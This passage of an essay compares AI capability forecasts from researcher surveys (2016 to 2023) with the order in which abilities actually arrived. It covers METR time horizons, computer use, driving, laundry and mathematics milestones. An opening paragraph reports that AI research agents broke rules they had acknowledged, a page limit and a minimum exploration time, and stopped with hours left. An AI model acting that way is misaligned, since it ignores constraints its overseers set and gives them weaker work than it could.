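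If missing feedback is the main obstacle, training on checkable tasks should improve checkable work much more than uncheckable work. Researchers could test this by training a model only on mathematics and code, and having experts grade its research, legal opinions or diagnoses from before and after, without knowing which version produced them. Some ability may carry over. Opus 4.8 produced much worse literature reviews and writing in trial runs without extended reasoning, which developers teach largely on problems with checkable answers. But the agents' main failures appeared both with and without extended reasoning, so whatever carried over did not include judgement about which experiments were worth running.

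Missing knowledge is the easiest of these explanations to test, because researchers can supply it. They could give one agent the full history of a project, and give a second agent and a skilled newcomer only the question. If only the agent with the history did well, the problem would be missing knowledge. Kirgis and colleagues think their agents lacked one unusual kind of knowledge, a sense of how much an AI can do in an hour. An agent can revise a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon, yet these agents stopped with hours to spare. They also broke rules they had acknowledged, including the page limit and the minimum time for exploration, and a longer briefing would not have prevented that.

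## In what order abilities have arrived, and what forecasters expected

In 2016, AI researchers expected machines to fold laundry about 30 years before they could match the best undergraduates in a mathematics competition. They made these forecasts before language models became useful, and enough has happened since to test them.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 352 researchers who had published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences the year before. It asked them when 32 milestones would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. One milestone was to fold laundry as well and as fast as the median employee of a clothing shop. Another was to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics competition for North American undergraduates. A third was to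 "routinely and autonomously" come up with and prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish.

The survey asked some respondents for the year by which they thought a milestone had an even chance of being reached, and others for the chance of reaching it within a fixed number of years. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, uses the first group's medians, which were 2021 or 2022 for laundry, 2051 for the Putnam and 2066 for theorems. The second group's median estimates of the chance of success within ten years were 55% for laundry and 5% for each of the mathematical milestones.

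The two groups gave different answers, although their questions should have produced matching ones. The median respondent in the second group gave machines an even chance at the Putnam only after 50 years, 15 years later than the first group did. When Grace and colleagues combined the two groups, the date for theorems was about 2060. The exact years therefore mean little, but both groups expected machines to do laundry long before mathematics.

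### Laundry stayed five years away

For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues asked 296 researchers about many of the same milestones, mostly in late 2019. They also published the raw answers from 2016. Alexander reports the results of another survey from the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT. The table shows the number of years until the median respondent expected a 50% chance of success.

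| Survey | Folding laundry | Matching the best Putnam entrants | Proving publishable theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5.5 | 35 | 50 |
| 2019 | 10 | 12.5 | 20 |
| 2022 | 5 | 5 | 15 |

By 2019 the median ten-year chances had also changed, to 80% for laundry and 50% for the Putnam, the latter a tenfold rise in three years. The best-known language model of 2019 was GPT-2, which could not keep count of a few frogs on a log. Many researchers had therefore stopped expecting a long wait for mathematical reasoning well before any language model was good at it.

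The wording of the survey also changed. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked when each milestone would be "achieved and made public", which should happen later than when it becomes feasible. This could explain why the forecast for laundry moved later, but not why the forecast for the Putnam moved earlier. The small samples are a bigger problem, since only 14 to 27 people answered each version of each of these questions. They also disagreed widely. At least a quarter of those who gave a date for the Putnam in 2019 still put it 50 or more years away. The change for the Putnam was significant in one statistical test but not in another.

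Alexander suspects that many respondents didn't calculate their answers but picked a number of years that sounded right for a problem that is hard but not hopeless. Someone who answers this way may give the same number six years later. The forecasts for laundry fit his suspicion, since they put it about as many years away in 2022 as in 2016. But the forecasts for mathematics don't, because they shortened by much more than the six years that had passed.

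*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger survey, conducted in 2023, which questioned 2,778 researchers and collected about 250 answers for each task. Respondents expected machines to manage both the laundry and Putnam tasks within ten years. They expected machines to wire a new house in 17 years, prove publishable theorems in 22, and solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 27. These figures combine both forms of the question, so the 22 years for theorems does not mean that researchers had become more pessimistic since 2022.

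Researchers also expected their own work to be among the last that machines took over. In 2016, the median time until machines could replace truck drivers was 10 to 13 years, depending on where respondents had studied, compared with 31 to 46 years for surgeons and 80 to 124 years for AI researchers. In 2023, when Grace and colleagues asked for an occupation likely to be among the last that machines could fully automate, respondents named computing and mathematical jobs most often. This may be partly because people know the difficulties of their own job better than those of an electrician's job. But the answers also show that researchers widely expected abstract thinking to come late.

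### How the forecasts turned out

Machines have almost certainly reached the Putnam milestone. The milestone requires matching the very best entrants, so the olympiad gold medal of July 2025 was not enough to establish this. Since then, models have solved research problems that specialists had failed to solve, and a model that can do that should be able to match the best undergraduates on an exam. The median forecast from 2016 was about 25 years too late.

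The theorem milestone is harder to judge. OpenAI produced many proofs in 2026, and top journals would probably publish some of them once referees have checked them. But its staff chose the problems, whereas the milestone requires the machine to come up with the theorems itself. Human involvement also complicates the Millennium Prize question from 2023, which required a solution "without more input from humans", because OpenAI's staff passed ideas between groups of agents during the work on Navier–Stokes. Machines have reached neither milestone on a strict reading, but on a looser one they solved a famous problem three years after researchers had predicted it would take 27 years, and well before the date those researchers gave for wiring a house.

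Laundry folding has taken longer than forecasters expected. When Alexander graded the milestones in about 2023, no robot had met the standard, although the 2016 date had already passed. Robotics companies have since released films of machines folding shirts and towels. A film can show that a robot can fold a shirt, but not how often it drops one or whether it can keep up with a shop employee for an afternoon.

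Researchers were also wrong about Angry Birds, a video game in which the player aims a catapult at towers of blocks. In both 2016 and 2022, they expected it to be the first of the milestones that machines would reach, but Alexander found that people still played better. This is only weak evidence that the game is hard for machines, because large laboratories may not have tried it. Zhang and colleagues point out that university teams, which usually have less computing power, have won the annual competition in most years.

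Alexander also compared the order in which the 2022 respondents expected machines to reach the milestones with the order in which machines reached them. The correlation was only about 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relation. Machines had reached only nine milestones by then, so the figure is rough. But the judges Alexander cites credited ChatGPT with five of the nine, and three months before its release, respondents had expected those five to take between four and ten years.

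Specialists in forecasting did no better on mathematics. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, experts gave an AI system an 8.6% chance of winning olympiad gold by 2025. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on earlier questions, gave it 2.3%. An event with an 8.6% chance happens about once in 12 tries, so a single surprise is weak evidence against the experts' judgement. It is stronger evidence against the superforecasters', because a 2.3% chance is only about one in 43. In the same year, the median researcher in the survey gave machines an even chance of being able to match the best Putnam entrants by 2027. The questions differ, and the researchers' date was two years later, but their forecast seems to have been much closer to the truth than the superforecasters'.

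### The same yardstick for nine benchmarks

Researchers need a common scale to compare how fast different abilities improve, because surveys record only expectations and most milestones are either met or not. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) uses the time horizon as that scale and estimates it for nine existing benchmarks.

METR's usual method needs a model's result on every task, but most benchmarks publish only an overall score. METR therefore assumed that success falls with task length at the same rate as on its own software tasks. On those tasks, each doubling of length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A model with a horizon of 100 minutes would succeed on about 65% of 50-minute tasks, 35% of 200-minute tasks and 23% of 400-minute tasks.

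METR could then estimate a model's horizon from its overall score. Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks take people 5 minutes, the other half take 20, and a model scores 50%. A horizon of 10 minutes fits, because it implies 65% on the short tasks and 35% on the long ones. When METR tried this shortcut on its own tasks, the estimate was always within a factor of two of the full method's, and usually within 25%.

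Graduate-level science questions, contest mathematics and programming all had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require a model to operate a computer through its ordinary screens and web pages. They were growing at a similar rate, which put computer use about two years behind. Tesla's self-driving software was improving far more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months, though METR used a different measure for it, based on how long the system runs between failures.

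How late an ability arrives depends heavily on these rates. A fiftyfold gap takes a little under two years to close at one doubling every four months, but more than nine years at one doubling every 20 months.

The gap in computer use is probably real, but its size depends on rough estimates. One of METR's researchers, who had taken the AIME himself, estimated how long its questions take people by assuming that the longest takes five times as long as the shortest. He then lengthened the times to allow for failure, using a 10% chance of success on the last question, so a question allotted about 24 minutes of the exam counts as a task of about four hours. METR acknowledges that the times would be shorter for top contestants. There would still be a gap without the AIME estimates, because METR measured human times for most of its own software tasks, and those also produced a horizon of about 100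 minutes.

The other side of the comparison is OSWorld, a benchmark in which models carry out everyday computer tasks by looking at images of the screen. OSWorld published only overall scores. People completed about 72% of its tasks, so a model can reach human level while failing more than a quarter of them. METR had no other closely similar benchmark and describes its estimate as very uncertain.

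METR also points out that benchmarks are easier than real work, because researchers build them from tasks they can run and score easily. Developers can train models on such tasks with reinforcement learning, so progress on benchmarks may be faster than elsewhere. These benchmarks test hardly any of the skills needed for nursing and management, the two most common well-paid occupations in the United States.

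If the time horizon for computer use kept doubling every four months from two minutes in March 2025, it would have reached about 45 minutes by September 2026. That extrapolated figure is still far below the 16 hours or more that METR measured on software tasks in the spring of 2026.

### Seeing, clicking and driving

Poor vision doesn't fully explain the gap in computer use. OSWorld reports that 75% of the failures examined involved inaccurate mouse clicks, so a model could select the right button and still miss it. But METR found a similar gap on WebArena, a set of web tasks in which models can read the structure of each page as text, so inaccurate clicking can't be the main problem there. Matthew Barnett's web-browsing agent of early 2025 kept rereading the same pages, a failure that has nothing to do with fine vision.

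Models are much better at answering questions about what they see. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR did not turn these scores into a time horizon, because a longer video is not necessarily harder. A question about the colour of a car can be answered at a glance, however long the video is. To test this, METR ran a small model on 3,000 questions from another benchmark, which records how much of each video a viewer needs to see to answer, and found no clear relationship between that length and the model's accuracy.

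Driving requires using sight to control a vehicle, which is different from answering questions about a video. A driver has to notice a cyclist, guess what the cyclist will do, and brake in time, and a mistake can't be undone. In 2019 the median respondent to a survey by Zhang and colleagues expected that within ten years an autonomous vehicle would drive more safely and efficiently than the median person across a wide range of conditions. Waymo's taxis have carried members of the public without a driver since 2020, but only in areas the company has chosen, and the milestone requires a vehicle that can cope almost anywhere.

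METR's figures for Tesla show how quickly one system is improving, but not how it compares with human drivers. To make that comparison, researchers would need to know how often people make equally serious mistakes on the same roads. People rarely record a mistake that doesn't end in a crash, whereas a self-driving system's records may include every time somebody has to take over. The system can therefore seem to fail more often than a person even if it drives equally well.

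### A dated record

The table lists early results at human level, or the latest evidence that machines had not reached it, and states the human standard in each case. Deep Blue, the chess computer, relied mainly on search and hand-written rules. Pluribus, the poker program, learned by playing against itself and searched ahead during play, but did not use a neural network. The other dated results come from neural networks, in some cases combined with other software.

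| Ability | First result at human level | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1997 | World champion |
| Labelling photographs | 2015 | A trained annotator |
| Poker | 2019 | Top professionals |
| Transcribing varied accents in noise | 2022 | A typical person |
| History essays | 2023 | High-school pupils with high grades |
| Unfamiliar grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | December 2024 | The average person |
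| Olympiad proofs | July 2025 | Gold medallists |
| An open problem in mathematics | May 2026 | Specialists who had not solved it |
| Operating a computer by sight | Well short in March 2025 | People, who complete 72% of OSWorld tasks |
| Answering an open-ended question in AI research | Not reached in tests of July 2026 | Researchers, at conference standard |
| Driving in a wide range of conditions | Not established | The median driver |
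| Folding laundry | Not established | A shop employee |

The dates for speech and essays are Alexander's gradings, and other judges might choose different years. The table's standards are also uneven. Machines had to beat the world champion in chess but only a typical person in transcription, which makes chess look harder than it was. In StarCraft, a strategy video game, DeepMind's program AlphaStar ranked in the top 0.15% of players on the European server by 2019, but it still failed the survey's milestone because it had not beaten the very best.

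A first success also doesn't show that a model is reliable. A model can win a gold medal in July and make a mistake on an easier problem in August. For laundry and driving, people mostly want reliability, because a robot that ruins one shirt in 50 is not much use in a shop. A mathematician can throw away 49 bad proofs and keep the good one, so part of the delay in physical work may come from its stricter standard.

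### The three camps against the record

People who expected reasoning to come late can point to the ten years between labelling photographs and olympiad proofs. They were right that reasoning would come after perception, and those who expected human-level reasoning in the 2020s were also right about how long it would take. But they were wrong about action, which many of them grouped with perception and pattern recognition as things networks would master first. The 2016 survey's date for laundry reflects the same assumption. Machines now prove theorems at a level very few people can reach, but nobody has shown that a robot can fold clothes as well and as fast as a shop employee.

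Geoffrey Hinton's view that reasoning grows out of the same learning as perception fits the neural-network results from 2015 to 2026 fairly well. Networks learned to label pictures, then to transcribe speech and write essays, and then to prove theorems. But the first camp would have predicted much the same sequence, so the dates can't settle whether reasoning needed a new idea, which is what the two camps disagree about. Hinton's account also doesn't obviously explain why a network that can see and reason should have trouble handling a shirt.

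The third camp predicted that trouble. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett both expected abstract reasoning to arrive well before skilled physical work, and results since early 2025 have mostly matched their forecasts. Labelling photographs fits their view less well, because sight is old in evolutionary terms, yet machines mastered this part of it early. The failed research papers of July 2026 fit Erdil's forecast poorly, because he expected scientific reasoning, including AI research, to be among the first abilities machines mastered. Barnett limited his forecast to reasoning with answers that are easy to check, so the same failures count in his favour. He also expected agents that operate computers to come later than theorem provers, which agrees with METR's comparison.

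Andrew Ng proposed that AI can probably automate any mental task that takes a person less than a second. This rule fits labelling a photograph and recognising a spoken word, but it fits clicking on the right button less well. People do that in about a second without thinking, yet eight years after Ng proposed the rule, it was behind most of the failures that OSWorld examined. Newer models may have overcome this, but the rule was still wrong about which quick tasks would be easy, because it is based only on how long a person needs to think, not on how precisely they have to act.

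The rule also doesn't account for what makes laundry hard. Deciding where to grip a sleeve takes a fraction of a second, but the robot has to make hundreds of these decisions, and each one changes the shape of the cloth for the next. Folding resembles a long chain of reasoning, in which an early mistake spoils later steps, but unlike someone rereading written reasoning, the robot can't go back to see what the shirt looked like before.

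### Which perception and which reasoning

Much of the argument about order disappears once people say which abilities they mean. Perception can mean labelling a picture or using sight to act in a room. Reasoning can mean solving contest problems or deciding what to do when a question has no agreed answer. Pairing each meaning of perception with each meaning of reasoning gives four comparisons, and they don't all produce the same order.

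| | Reasoning as contest problems | Reasoning as open-ended research |
|---|---|---|
| **Perception as labelling pictures** | Perception came first, by ten years | Perception came first, by at least 11 years |
| **Perception as acting in a room** | Reasoning came first | Neither has reached the stated standard |

People who work on image recognition tend to make the comparison in the top left, and roboticists tend to make the one below it. Both groups describe the record correctly.

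Only the bottom-right comparison is still undecided. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked when an AI could take a one-sentence research question in machine learning, carry out a study, and write a paper good enough for a leading conference, without further help. Respondents expected this in 19 years, and laundry folding in less than ten. The agents whose two papers failed in July 2026 had at least done all the engineering, so AI could well write such a paper before it can fold laundry. Finding out would require reviewers who don't know which papers come from machines, and a timed test in which a robot and a shop employee fold the same pile of clothes.
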